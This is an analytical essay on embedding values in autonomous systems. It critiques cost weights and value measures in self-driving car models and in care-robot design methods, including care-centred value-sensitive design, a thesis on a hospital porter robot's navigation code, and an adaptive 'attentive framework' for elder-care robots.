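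*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between values, which orient preferences, norms, which define what people expect in a particular context, and moral judgements, which determine which expectations are right. Sierra and colleagues can answer part of this criticism because they require preferences to depend on properties relevant to the value, such as equal pay for men and women. A list of these properties gives some of the reasons behind a preference but does not explain why the properties matter.

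### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (2021), Umbrello and Yampolskiy instead propose building a self-driving car's decision-making on the belief-desire-intention model. Beliefs are the car's information about its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are the actions it is carrying out to achieve them. At the crosswalk, a car might believe that a parked vehicle blocks its view, desire to harm nobody, and therefore intend to slow down.

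The model lets engineers see why the car chose an action as well as what it did. It also separates high-level decisions from the controllers that steer and brake, so engineers can formally verify the decisions, that is, prove that they always satisfy a stated requirement. In contrast, an investigator looking at Thornton's car would find a table of optimised numbers and have to work backward to explain a particular speed.

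Umbrello and Yampolskiy admit that the rigid structure rules out built-in learning, planning and adaptation. They did not build or test a car. Verification would also cover only the decision-making code. If the car had a false belief that the crosswalk was clear, it could follow its verified rules and still hit someone. A POMDP represents the car's uncertainty, which matters most when the view is blocked. A designer might combine the two by using probabilities to form beliefs and explicit rules to act on them, but would then have to decide how probable something must be to count as a belief.

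### Measures rest on further value judgements

Kroes and van de Poel's doubts about measuring values apply to all these models. They argue that engineers can check a thermometer against other instruments and well-tested theories, but that no comparable network of theory supports a measure of safety or fairness.

In the crosswalk model, someone had to judge that 6 m/s was fast enough to penalise and that failing to yield was ten times as bad. Accident data could show how likely a pedestrian is to die at that speed, but not how much longer journeys should take to reduce the risk. Noriega and Plaza assume that a system's alignment with a value can be assessed objectively, but the assessment depends on which goal the designers chose to represent that value. Two cities could measure water use equally well and still disagree about whether it is a good measure of sustainability.

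The objection means that a precise score is no more objective than the judgements behind it, so an alignment of 0.475 should not persuade anyone who disputes the definition of fairness. Some measures are still better than others, and scoring a car's safety by its colour would clearly be wrong.

### Values without a common scale

Adding costs together assumes that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. Many people would deny that any amount of saved time makes up for a death. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that their focus on consequences "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that share a common scale. Noriega and Plaza list the issue among their open questions.

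Designers can keep a value off the common scale by making it a rule. But a rule never to risk hitting anyone would keep the car parked, because the chance of a hidden pedestrian is never exactly zero. The designers have to tolerate some risk. If they tell the car to slow down whenever the chance exceeds 0.5%, it will behave exactly like the car with penalties of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 5 for slowing down.

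The two cars behave differently once circumstances change. Suppose a passenger is late for a flight and the penalty for delay rises from 5 to 50. The car with weights will now keep its speed at a 5% chance of hitting someone, while the car with the rule will still slow down at 0.5%. Designers who write a rule still have to judge what risk is acceptable, but a passenger's hurry can't change that judgement. This is a good reason to use rules for serious harms and weights for matters such as comfort and fuel.

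AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes conflict-sensitive design, a way to deal with such conflicts earlier, in which developers make them explicit throughout design and operation. In one of the article's examples, a car can hit a roadside barrier or continue and injure a dog. Many people would think that a program that compared the repair bill with the vet's bill, as it could, leaves out what matters. According to AIhub, developers typically optimise today's autonomous systems for safety and efficiency, and not necessarily for social acceptance or ethical values.

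### Meeting the measure and losing the value

A measure can also fail to track the value it stands for. Thornton's baseline car slowed down when it could see less of the road and sped up when it could see more, as its designer had specified. The amount of unseen road was a reasonable proxy for danger, but it understated the danger when a person was in one small unseen patch.

Osman and d'Inverno imagine a similar failure in uHelp. Suppose the app measures give and take by comparing how often members ask for help with how often others choose them to help. If some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, the app stops them from asking for help, to keep exchanges fair. Osman and d'Inverno would correct this by counting how often members offer help instead. Members might then make offers they expect nobody to accept.

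The alignment formula can also hide failures. The first definition of equality in the prisoner's dilemma compares the gap between the players before and after each step. When the formula adds up these changes along a path, the intermediate gaps cancel out, leaving only the difference between the gaps at the start and the end. If one player takes all the winnings for five rounds and the other takes them all for the next five, they finish equal, and the game scores the same as ten rounds of cooperation. A car that had a near miss and recovered could likewise get a perfect safety score. To prevent this, designers would have to give the near miss a penalty that the recovery does not cancel.

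### What people can check

Defenders of explicit numbers can reply that people can find such faults because someone wrote the numbers down. A human driver also trades safety against time, but nobody can look up how much weight the driver gives to each. Anyone who knows the two-action car's weights can calculate that a collision counts the same as 13 minutes of waiting, and can demand a change before the car goes on the road.

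As printed, Osman and d'Inverno's property for balanced give and take holds when a member's requests outnumber their offers, and the satisfaction score rises as the imbalance grows. A member who made five requests for every offer would count as fair, and one who did the reverse would count as unfair. They state the norm correctly elsewhere, so this is probably a slip, but a program that copied the formula would reward the people the single mothers wanted to keep out. A smaller oddity is that their alignment formula divides by the number of properties instead of by their total importance, so a perfectly fair community in the example above would score only 0.75.

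Thornton describes the penalty for driving too fast as "orders of magnitude lower than the collision cost", but the largest penalty in Thornton's list of rewards is only ten times as large. If the penalty for failing to yield applies at every time step, as is usual in such models, a car that passes a pedestrian quickly collects fewer penalties than one that passes slowly. The small penalty for speeding might not offset this.

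Reading the numbers does not reveal every problem, however. It took a simulation to show that Thornton's car would get stuck. There was little sign of this in the rewards, because the cause lay partly in the steering software and the model of the sensors. Inspection also works best when there is a sentence to compare the formula with, as there was for give and take. If that sentence misses what people care about, the formula may match it perfectly and the comparison will not expose the problem. The fairness measure that shut out unpopular volunteers contained no mathematical error, and the volunteers themselves are the people most likely to notice what was wrong with it.

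## Care robots: values taken from a practice

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe wants designers to study how people already care for one another before settling any requirements. An engineer has usually written a formula for good care before a nurse can notice that it leaves something out. Van Wynsberghe published her version of value-sensitive design, care-centred VSD, from 2012 onwards. It deals with care robots, which she defines as robots that assist nurses in their work.

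### Why the method starts from a practice

Healthcare has many lists of values. Van Wynsberghe's 2011 lecture, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, cites the World Health Organization, which names patient safety, satisfaction and human dignity, and a nursing home's mission statement, which names compassion and integrity. She argues that such words take on meaning only when particular people act on them in a particular place, and that how a caregiver does something matters as well as what they do.

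Van Wynsberghe gives the example of a nurse bathing a patient. The nurse draws the curtain, which protects privacy, and chats with the patient, which builds trust. The nurse also judges the temperature of the water and how hard to scrub, which takes competence. The trust matters after the bath too, because patients who trust their nurse are more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take their medicine. A robot that washed people perfectly could therefore make other parts of their care worse. An engineer who analysed washing as an isolated task would miss this, so van Wynsberghe tells designers to study practices. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* quotes her definition of a care practice, which covers the attitudes, actions and interactions of people and things that together bring about care values.

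Van Wynsberghe also wanted to answer Manders-Huits's charge that VSD cannot tell genuine moral values from preferences. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016), she uses care ethics as the moral theory that VSD lacks. Care ethics starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities instead of duties or consequences. She grants that designers could use another theory.

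Her framework has five components:

- **Context:** a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home.
- **Practice:** for example lifting, bathing, feeding or delivering sheets.
- **Actors:** everyone and everything involved, including the robot.
- **Type of robot:** one that assists a caregiver, enables the caregiver to do more, or replaces the caregiver.
- **Moral elements:** attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

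The moral elements come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who assigns one to each of four phases of care. Someone notices a need (attentiveness), takes it on (responsibility), does the work (competence), and finds out how the other person responds (responsiveness, which van Wynsberghe's lecture calls reciprocity).

Designers who use the framework therefore still have a short list of values, and they look to the practice to learn what each value requires. Van Wynsberghe holds that the four elements cover everything in the official lists. This seems doubtful for privacy, which none of the four clearly includes, even though the curtain in her own example protects it.

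To apply the method, a researcher describes the practice as it really happens and works out how the values appear in it and who is responsible for what. The researcher then describes the robot, describes the practice again with the robot in it, compares the two descriptions of the practice, and recommends changes. The method applies only to care practices, which in van Wynsberghe's view must respond to another person's need and meet it through interaction between caregiver and care receiver.

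### Lifting a patient with three machines

Van Wynsberghe's worked example is a nursing home where nurses move patients from bed to chair with a remote-controlled mechanical lift. The nurse and patient can't make eye contact because the patient hangs too high and the nurse is watching the remote. Van Wynsberghe compares this lift with two Japanese robots. RI-MAN lifts a patient by itself. HAL is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a nurse wears and that takes part of the patient's weight.

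| Moral element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse's attention may be on the remote | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |
| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and lift | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and exoskeleton |
| Competence | The lift has the right angle and speed but no social skill | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and exoskeleton |
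| Reciprocity | The nurse judges when the lift is complete | Left to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |

She concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, because patients there need to trust their nurses. With RI-MAN, patients would learn to trust a machine, and she asks whether they would still trust the nurse later. She allows that the verdict on RI-MAN might differ in a private home.

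The comparison shows how two machines for the same task can affect a relationship differently, which an engineer would miss by comparing only their lifting capacity. But its conclusion depends heavily on what RI-MAN would replace. The existing lift already rules out touch and eye contact, so RI-MAN would mainly take away the nurse's presence and judgement, whereas HAL would restore the lost contact. The argument also depends on the assumption that being lifted by a nurse builds trust. Some patients may find being carried by a nurse humiliating and prefer a machine, and van Wynsberghe's lecture reports no evidence from patients on this.

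### A robot porter at a Dutch company

Landuyt (2026) tried the method as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology for his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*. The firm had ten to twenty professionals and roots in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines. It was already using a Tiago, PAL Robotics' wheeled robot with arms, in healthcare projects. Landuyt worked on how the robot should move through corridors as a porter, carrying supplies or waste past staff, visitors and patients.

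It isn't obvious that a porter robot's movement near people counts as a care practice by van Wynsberghe's test. Her examples include delivering food and sheets, but a wheelchair user whom the robot passes in a corridor has not asked it for anything. Landuyt treats this movement as a form of care at a distance, because a porter that drives aggressively can make a place of recovery feel dangerous.

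He first suspected that engineers neglect care values because they lack the will to serve them. After interviewing four of the firm's engineers, he decided that they lacked methods. One told him that the ultimate goal was to help patients, but that during technical work "you don't really think about [the values] that much". The project lead said they left validation until the last moment because they had no structure for it. Engineers have an obvious reason to tell an intern that they care about patients. Their admissions about daily work are more credible because they are unflattering.

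### One word, two meanings

Landuyt counts 19 people in his first round of interviews, including care workers, managers, medical staff and engineers, but he did not study them all in the same way. He interviewed the four engineers for 45 to 60 minutes each. In the care home, he mostly observed interviews that a partner project conducted with its own questions, and he added questions of his own while the robot was on site.

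His first finding is that caregivers and engineers used the same words for different things.

| Value | What caregivers meant | What engineers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | Detecting obstacles with sensors |
| Responsibility | Relieving staff of work | Being liable if the robot fails |
| Competence | Patients trust the robot enough to walk behind it | The robot completes its task |
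| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | The robot signals that it has registered a command |
| Reciprocity | A shared moment, such as coffee together | A pleasant extra |
| Justice | Older people are not left out | One standard solution for everyone |

In one of Landuyt's examples, an engineer described attentiveness as "a trigger", where a sensor detects that a patient has left the bed and sends an alarm. In another, a caregiver, by contrast, said of the robot, "It is not just moving it goes with you."

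The questions may explain part of the gap. Landuyt's script for healthcare workers stated that in nursing, attentiveness "means noticing small changes", and then asked whether a robot should see a person merely as an obstacle. Anyone who heard that introduction would probably give an answer close to the one in the table. The two groups may also have been describing different parts of the same value. A nurse who hopes the robot will save work can still want to know who is liable if it knocks somebody over. The finding is still useful to a design team, because without it an engineer could build the bed alarm, report that the robot was attentive, and never learn that the nurses had asked for something else.

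Landuyt used van de Poel's values hierarchy, with care at the top, to connect the two vocabularies. He chose three of the six values and worked down to requirements for the navigation software.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can tell from the robot's motion where it is going | The software must signal its intention through movement, for instance by turning before driving off |
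| Attentiveness | People take priority over objects | The weights in the software must vary with the distance to people |
| Justice | No single standard for every setting | Staff must be able to switch between hospital and care-home settings |

The first row loses much of what the caregivers meant. They wanted patients to feel heard, and a robot could make its route clear while ignoring everyone it passed. The norm is an appropriate but insufficient response to the value. Landuyt also used the requirements mainly to choose among existing programs, since the firm adapts software far more often than it writes new software.

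### Cost weights in inherited code

The firm's standard option was Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. When a person blocks the way, Nav2 tends to stop or rotate on the spot. Landuyt compared Nav2 with social momentum, an approach that Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed to make a robot's intentions easy to read. He adapted early social momentum code to run on the Tiago.

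Every twentieth of a second, the adapted program generates 250 possible paths, projects each one three seconds ahead, and gives it a total cost:

*J* = *w*₁*G* + *w*₂*O* + *w*₃*M*.

Here *G* is the cost of being far from the goal, *O* is the cost of coming near obstacles, *M* is the social cost, and the *w*s are their weights.

The social cost depends on whether the robot and a person will pass each other on the left or the right. Suppose they face each other 4 metres apart, with positions measured from the midpoint between them. The robot is at (−2, 0) and moves at (0.4, 0.1) metres per second, so it is drifting to its left. The person is at (2, 0) and walks straight ahead at (−1, 0). For each of them, the program calculates *xv* − *yu*, where (*x*, *y*) is the position and (*u*, *v*) is the velocity. The result is −0.2 for the robot and 0 for the person, so the sum, *L*, is −0.2. If the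 robot drifted to its right instead, *L* would be +0.2. The sign of *L* therefore indicates the side on which they will pass, and the robot makes its choice of side clear by keeping the sign constant.

Landuyt found that earlier programmers had written the weights into the code as fixed numbers. If *L* keeps its sign from one time step to the next, the program subtracts 11 times the size of *L* from the cost, or 2.2 in this example. If the sign flips, the program adds 10 to it. The goal term has a weight of 2. Users could change these numbers only by editing the source code, and no nurse or patient had discussed them.

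This is the best-supported result in the thesis, since Landuyt prints the lines of code, but his interpretation of them is weaker. He divides 11 by 2 and concludes that the robot values politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. But the two terms measure different quantities, so their weights cannot be compared directly. In the example above, keeping to one side lowers the total by 2.2 in a time step, while a path that lowered the goal term by 2 would lower the total by 4, so the robot would choose that path even though the goal term has the smaller weight. The same code multiplies the term for fixed obstacles by 5 and the term for moving ones by 1, and by Landuyt's reasoning the robot would value avoiding walls five times as highly as avoiding people. To learn what a weight does, an engineer has to find out how large each term usually gets.

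Less obviously, the program rewards the robot for making its sidestep more pronounced as well as for sticking to it, because the reward grows with the size of *L*. This may help explain why the robot took longer routes in the simulations. In a narrow passage, its path was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance, compared with 1.2 for Nav2.

The Tiago's wheels let it slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives people no warning. Landuyt deliberately made his version turn first, like a car, and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second. The simulator's animated pedestrians were visible on the screen but not to the robot's laser scanner, so he wrote a program that passed their exact positions to the navigation software. This gave the simulated robot better information than a real Tiago, whose navigation relies on a scanner about 20 centimetres above the floor.

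### Whether the method skipped a stage

Landuyt's second finding is that care-centred VSD gives engineers no help when such choices arise. Van Wynsberghe's third step describes the robot and her fourth analyses the practice with the robot in it. Between these steps, someone has to choose software, write code and run simulations. One of the engineers said the method offered "limited guidance for day-to-day development behavior". Landuyt argues that the defaults of existing tools fill this gap, so a package built to minimise travel time will favour speed unless somebody intervenes.

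He overstates the case when he calls the original method linear. Van Wynsberghe wrote in 2016 that a team might go through all six steps and then repeat the last four with a new prototype. But an engineer who repeats the steps still doesn't learn from them what to look for in a cost function, so the criticism of their content holds.

To fill the gap, Landuyt added a development stage modelled on VSD's technical investigations and a standard design cycle. Engineers first check the software they inherit for built-in priorities. They then test the robot in a simulator where it can detect people, and record every departure from the requirements and the reason for it. He also suggests giving care staff a slider between urgency and comfort that would adjust the weights while the robot is running. This would make the choice explicit, but it would give control to the staff rather than to the patients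 in the corridor.

According to Landuyt, the engineers said little when he presented ethical requirements as text, but began to argue about details when he drew the process as a cycle. He was their colleague and had designed the diagram himself. He acknowledges that other researchers would find the result hard to reproduce.

### Whether hospitals and care homes want different robots

For the last stage, Landuyt showed short videos of both navigation programs to 20 people, including care workers, managers, engineers and a doctor. The videos, apparently recorded in simulation, covered three scenarios. In the first, the robot drives through a busy hallway. In the second, it meets a wheelchair user and a pedestrian in a tight space. In the third, a nurse rushes towards it to reach a patient while someone else approaches from behind. After each pair of videos, the participants chose the program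 they would want installed.

Landuyt reports that hospital staff preferred Nav2 because it kept its lane and was predictable, and that some found social momentum's yielding erratic. He says people in care homes preferred social momentum because they saw its yielding as attentive and Nav2's waiting as indifferent. He concludes that no single program can suit both settings, and calls the search for one "the generalist trap".

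The individual choices in his appendix do not support this. They cover 16 people, not 20. The table below gives the number who chose social momentum.

| Where the participant was based | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home for older people (7) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hospital (6) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinic or disability care (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All (16) | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Most of the care-home participants chose Nav2 in both everyday scenarios. In the busy hallway, 3 of the 7 care-home participants chose social momentum, compared with 1 of the 6 in the hospital group. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in three. In the narrow pass, most care-home participants (6 of 11) would have preferred Nav2 even if all four missing people were from care homes and chose social momentum.

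The choices differ far more between scenarios than between institutions. Fourteen of the 16 participants wanted Nav2 in the narrow pass, and fourteen wanted social momentum in the emergency. This supports a more modest version of Landuyt's conclusion, that people want a robot to behave differently when a nurse is running. The only patient listed was the only care-home participant to choose the yielding robot in the narrow pass. One patient is too few to show whether residents and staff disagree, but the question is worth studying.

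Participants may also have been reacting to something other than care values. Nav2 plans with a map of the whole building, while social momentum considers only what is nearby and had trouble with walls. Landuyt accepts that this explains some of social momentum's apparent inefficiency. In his measurements, social momentum moved more smoothly, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3 to 4 m/s³ in the everyday scenarios, against 12 to 14 for Nav2. But it often came within 45 centimetres of people, whereas Nav2 generally kept a greater distance in the busy hallway.

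Landuyt turned his findings into separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes, but these also have problems. He recommends that the hospital robot average more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the top speed he had allowed the social momentum program. He recommends that the care-home robot stop rather than steer around people, although he reports that people in care homes disliked Nav2 for stopping and waiting. In one place he recommends a small safety margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, and in another he recommends the reverse.

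In the first interviews, people talked a good deal about justice and patients' autonomy, but in the emergency they chose the program that cleared the way fastest. Landuyt concludes that prototypes uncover priorities that interviews miss. The responses show that people answer differently when given a concrete case. However, they were answering a question about a video, and a nurse with a real robot in the way might choose differently again.

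### What the case can support, and the Austrian study

Fixed weights determined how a care robot would treat people in its way, without any discussion among those people, and engineers and caregivers on one project attached different meanings to the same words. Evidence from one company and one robot is enough to show that this can happen, but how often it happens elsewhere is unknown. Many teams build on open-source navigation software and could check their own code in an afternoon. Claims about what hospitals and care homes want would require many more participants, including patients, and a comparison of two programs that treated people differently but avoided walls equally well.

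A field study in Austria, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, 2024), took more care over the beginning of the process. The researchers worked with a non-profit care provider and knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed van Wynsberghe's method. They accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each, in a care home or on home visits. They then interviewed six care workers and held three workshops, each with one resident and one care worker, using cards based on the components of her framework. Ten people took part in the interviews and workshops.

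Vetter and colleagues kept her attention to context, practice and actors but set Tronto's list aside, because participants' own ideas of good care might not match it. They arrived at five themes:

- trust that grows through time and routine;
- negotiation among the people involved in care;
- emotional care and reciprocity;
- care workers looking after themselves;
- the part that objects and surroundings play.

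The first theme fits van Wynsberghe's claim that trust develops in everyday practices such as bathing, although it does not show that a lifting robot would damage that trust. The fourth is harder to find among Tronto's elements, which mostly describe what a caregiver owes to others. A robot could score well on all four elements and still exhaust the staff, for example by taking over the physical work and leaving them only the emotionally draining conversations. Landuyt's caregivers came close to this theme when they defined responsibility as relief from work, but responsibility was not among the three values he turned into requirements.

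The Austrian researchers, who had no robot to test, wrote six short fictional scenes about robots in care to bring out tensions before anyone builds one. Their themes are therefore closer to what caregivers and residents said than Landuyt's requirements are. But no engineer has had to turn these themes into code, the step at which much of the meaning was lost in Landuyt's project.

Neither study compared a practice before and after a robot arrives, which is the comparison central to van Wynsberghe's method. Landuyt compared two versions of a robot, and his participants had to choose one. His simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths even when the robot was about to hit them, so nobody could observe how people and robot adjust to each other. To make van Wynsberghe's comparison, researchers would have to watch a real corridor for some weeks without the robot and some weeks with it, and ask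 staff and residents whether they wanted to keep it.

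## Value trade-offs made by the robot during care

Landuyt's slider would let care staff shift a robot's priority between urgency and comfort while it works. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, want the robot to make such trade-offs itself and adapt them to each patient. They fear that robots will otherwise turn the care of older people into "elderly management".

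### The argument for deciding at run time

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A carer works out what good care is in practice, with a particular patient. No general theory settles it beforehand.
2. Patients differ in how they want to be treated, and one patient's wishes can change.
3. Designers make their trade-offs before they have met the patient.
4. So designers should not make all the trade-offs, and a robot that gives good care has to make some of them at run time.

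The first premise comes from care ethics. A nurse who believes in a duty to help others still has to decide whom to help, when, how and how much, because the duty doesn't specify these things. Recent research supports the second. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), for example, found that individuality was the value mentioned second most often by the people consulted. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, add that some values, such as autonomy and dependency, take shape only as people and robots interact, and change over time.

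Poulsen and Burmeister use the third premise to criticise van Wynsberghe's care-centred VSD, which leaves trade-offs to designers and gives the robot no method for making its own. They accept that designers must still decide some things, such as how fast a robotic arm may move.

The conclusion that the robot should make these decisions goes a little further than Poulsen and Burmeister's premises. The premises show that some decisions should wait until somebody knows the patient, but that could be the patient, who could choose from a menu on the first day, or a nurse whom the robot calls. The conclusion also depends on the shortage of carers that Poulsen and Burmeister begin with, and on the assumption that situations vary too much for a menu to cover.

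### The attentive framework

Poulsen and Burmeister call their design the attentive framework and a robot built to it an Attento. The framework divides values into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic values are the ends of a care practice, and designers build them in permanently. Extrinsic values describe how a patient likes a carer to behave while pursuing those ends. When a robot bathes someone, hygiene, safety and privacy are intrinsic, while independence, social connectedness and quietness are extrinsic.

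The robot keeps a list of extrinsic values for each patient, in order of importance, and considers the highest ones first when it chooses an action. It keeps the list current in four ways:

1. It asks the patient or a guardian what the patient values.
2. It listens for what either of them tells it about those values.
3. It confers with other carers.
4. It checks its own understanding of what it has learned.

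Poulsen and Burmeister don't say whose wishes take priority when a patient and her daughter disagree. Such disagreements will be common in dementia care, where a patient's personality and values can change as the disease progresses.

According to *A New Design Approach and Framework for Elderly Care Robots* (Poulsen, Burmeister and Tien, 2018), the robot may not rank one intrinsic value above another or put an extrinsic value ahead of an intrinsic one. In Moor's terms, the robot is an implicit ethical agent about safety and an explicit one about quietness.

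### Knocking or going in

In one of Poulsen and Burmeister's scenarios, a nursing-home resident has woken late and is getting out of bed half dressed. A robot arrives outside the door to remind the resident to take some medicine. It assumes that the resident is awake but doesn't know that the resident is half dressed. The fixed value is wellbeing, which here requires the resident to get the reminder.

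| What the resident values most | What the robot considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Letting itself in | Knocks |
| Independence | Calling a human carer | Knocks |
| Social connectedness | Knocking or letting itself in | Lets itself in and gives the reminder |

The first reordering of the values changes only the robot's reason for knocking, while the second changes what it does. The sociable resident likes unexpected visits and ranks consent and privacy near the bottom and dignity last. In all three versions, the robot is trying to get the resident to take the medicine.

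Poulsen and Burmeister add that if this resident had also ranked privacy or dignity highly, the robot would probably have knocked or asked another patient or a carer to go in. But a half-dressed person who values privacy would hardly be better off with a neighbour walking in. So even a correct ranking of values doesn't determine what the robot should do, because the robot must also judge how each action would affect each value, and it can judge wrongly.

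### What the experts and the survey found

Poulsen and Burmeister built no robot. They describe the framework as "purely theoretical" and tested it by asking people about written scenarios.

In June and July 2017, a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist each considered three scenarios, in which the patient's top value changed three times. Three of the four thought the framework was sensitive to values and likely to deliver good, customised care. They disagreed on whether it was acceptable. All four objected to a robot giving comfort, and the computer scientist warned that a robot that kept checking its understanding of a patient's values could become "insufferable".

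They also objected to the robot persuading patients. The design allowed it to bring medicine to a patient's mouth, and the nurse said her profession's code ruled out threats and intimidation. The robotics academic pointed out that the patient might already have taken the dose without the robot detecting it. Poulsen and Burmeister removed direct persuasion from the scenarios before the next phase.

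That phase was an online survey in August and September 2017. It drew 102 people from around the world, 50 of whom completed it. They read two scenarios and imagined themselves as the older person. Each time the top value changed, they said whether the robot had respected the way they wanted to be treated and whether they would trust its decision.

| Top value | Felt respected (of 50) | Would trust the decision (of 50) |
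|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: autonomy | 45 | 40 |
| Scenario 1: respect | 40 | 30 |
| Scenario 1: dignity | 20 | 35 |
| Scenario 2: privacy | 45 | 48 |
| Scenario 2: independence | 41 | 39 |
| Scenario 2: social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

On average, 38 of the 50 respondents answered yes to each question. But when asked about the robot in general, without a known situation and decision, only 20% said they would trust it inherently. Another 66% said they would need to understand how it made its decisions, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it made them. About two thirds said they were likely or very likely to use such a robot.

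In the dignity row, 25 people said the robot had not treated them as they wished, more than said it had, yet 35 would trust its decision. Respondents may have trusted the robot to get the medicine taken while disliking its manner. If so, the trust figures are a poor measure of how well the robot weighed their values.

Respondents also read about the robot's beliefs about their values and were asked to imagine that these beliefs were correct. The survey therefore tested whether people like a robot that acts on correct information, but not whether a robot can get that information, which is the harder problem. Respondents also didn't rate a robot with fixed behaviour for comparison. Only 12 of those who finished the survey were aged 50 to 79, and ten of them were likely to use the robot. Poulsen and Burmeister count this in the framework's favour, but they worry that some older people may be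 desperate enough for care to accept anything.

This evaluation showed that most of a small sample liked the idea, although Poulsen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had proven the framework's validity. A better test would have people use a working device, as in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026). Participants in that study answered reminders and picked up the wrong container, though without real medicine.

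### Which values are fixed

The framework depends on distinguishing intrinsic values from extrinsic ones, but the classification differs between publications. The 2018 paper's bathing example treats privacy, emergency help and comfort as extrinsic, while the 2019 paper treats privacy as intrinsic to bathing and includes the other two among the intrinsic care values. Dignity was last on the sociable resident's list, yet *Tackling Loneliness in Diverse Communities* (Burmeister, 2022), a talk prepared with Poulsen's help, places it with safety among the values that should never change. On that later view, the robot at the door would have had to consider the resident's dignity regardless of its position on the list.

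Poulsen and Burmeister can reply that the split between intrinsic and extrinsic values depends on the care practice, so privacy might be fixed for bathing and adjustable for delivering medicine. This doesn't explain two different answers about bathing. In the 2018 paper's procedure, experts consult regulations, nursing codes and care standards, then treat whatever these require as intrinsic and everything else as extrinsic. This would make designers more consistent, but it would also make a value negotiable just because these sources omit it.

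The same paper illustrates why the line is hard to draw. A designer might program a bathing robot to close the curtain to protect the patient's dignity, but some patients would feel shut in with a machine they don't trust, or fear that no carer would see them if they were drowning. The patient's dignity matters in either case, but the act that protects it varies. It may work better to divide each value into a minimum that designers guarantee and a remainder that patients can decide. For instance, the robot would never enter without consent while a patient was undressed, but beyond that it could be as formal or as sociable as the patient liked.

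Intrinsic values can also conflict with each other. Freedom and wellbeing are both on the 2019 list, but the robot cannot serve both if a patient refuses her medicine, and it is not allowed to rank them. Her preference for quietness or company doesn't resolve the conflict either. The framework provides no way to decide, and in this situation the medicine robot resorted to the persuasion that the experts rejected.

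### Small gains and large losses

Suppose the robot follows its ordering strictly, so that it compares actions by the top value and looks at the next one only to break a tie. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the sociable resident's choice might look like this:

| Action | Social connectedness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Let itself in | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Knock | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The robot goes in because 0.6 is more than 0.5, without considering the large loss of privacy. A robot that used weights would go in only if social connectedness counted more than eight times as much as privacy. Few people would give it that much weight while half dressed, even if they enjoy visitors.

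Poulsen and Burmeister may not intend such a strict rule, since they expect a second value to matter if it ranks highly. But they give no formula for how much it matters, so a programmer would have to supply one.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for choosing between people who want a robot at the same time. In its example, the robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Each user has scored, from 1 to 5, how much priority people in various conditions deserve, and the robot adds up the scores for the conditions that apply. By Bob's scores, Alice gets 5 for the child and 3 for urgency, and Bob gets 4 for age. The robot reveals one condition at a time to limit what it discloses, and Alice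 has priority under Bob's scores as soon as it reveals that she has a small child.

Adding scores lets several lesser concerns outweigh a greater one. By Alice's scores, someone who is elderly, in a hurry and anxious in crowds gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition, who gets 5. A strict ordering would put the person with the health condition first. However, each condition is either true or false, so the method doesn't account for how much each person stands to lose. Being slightly late counts as much as being about to miss a flight. The sum also treats a score of 4 as twice a score of 2, when Alice may have meant only that one group should come before another.

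In simulation, the robot's decisions matched the users' profiles and took no more than 1.5 seconds. If the profiles produce no agreement, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

Designers can also write exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a care robot for patients with diabetes that normally shows the next exercise after a minute's pause. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are, and it suspends the session if the exercise has caused a physical problem. A similar exception could stop the sociable resident's robot at the door until it knew that the resident was dressed. Such exceptions protect only against situations that someone has foreseen, which is the weakness of design-time decisions that Poulsen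 and Burmeister set out to avoid.

### Whether the robot needs to be conscious

In the 2019 paper, the robot uses "computational consciousness" to order values. Poulsen and Burmeister have in mind LIDA, a program by Bernard Baars and Stan Franklin that partly implements Baars's theory of human consciousness. They claim that the robot would perform some of the functions of consciousness, such as observing a situation and modelling a patient's values, but not that it would have experiences. They argue that without these functions, a robot told to provide good care might equate good care with avoiding harm and confine its patients to bed to prevent falls.

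A robot that confined people to bed would be a bad carer because its goal was incomplete, and designers could correct this by adding freedom of movement to the values it must respect. Reichert and colleagues' robot weighs people's priorities by adding up scores from a table. Reading a patient's mood or intentions is much harder, but that is a problem of perception and inference, and calling the solution "consciousness" doesn't help anyone build it.

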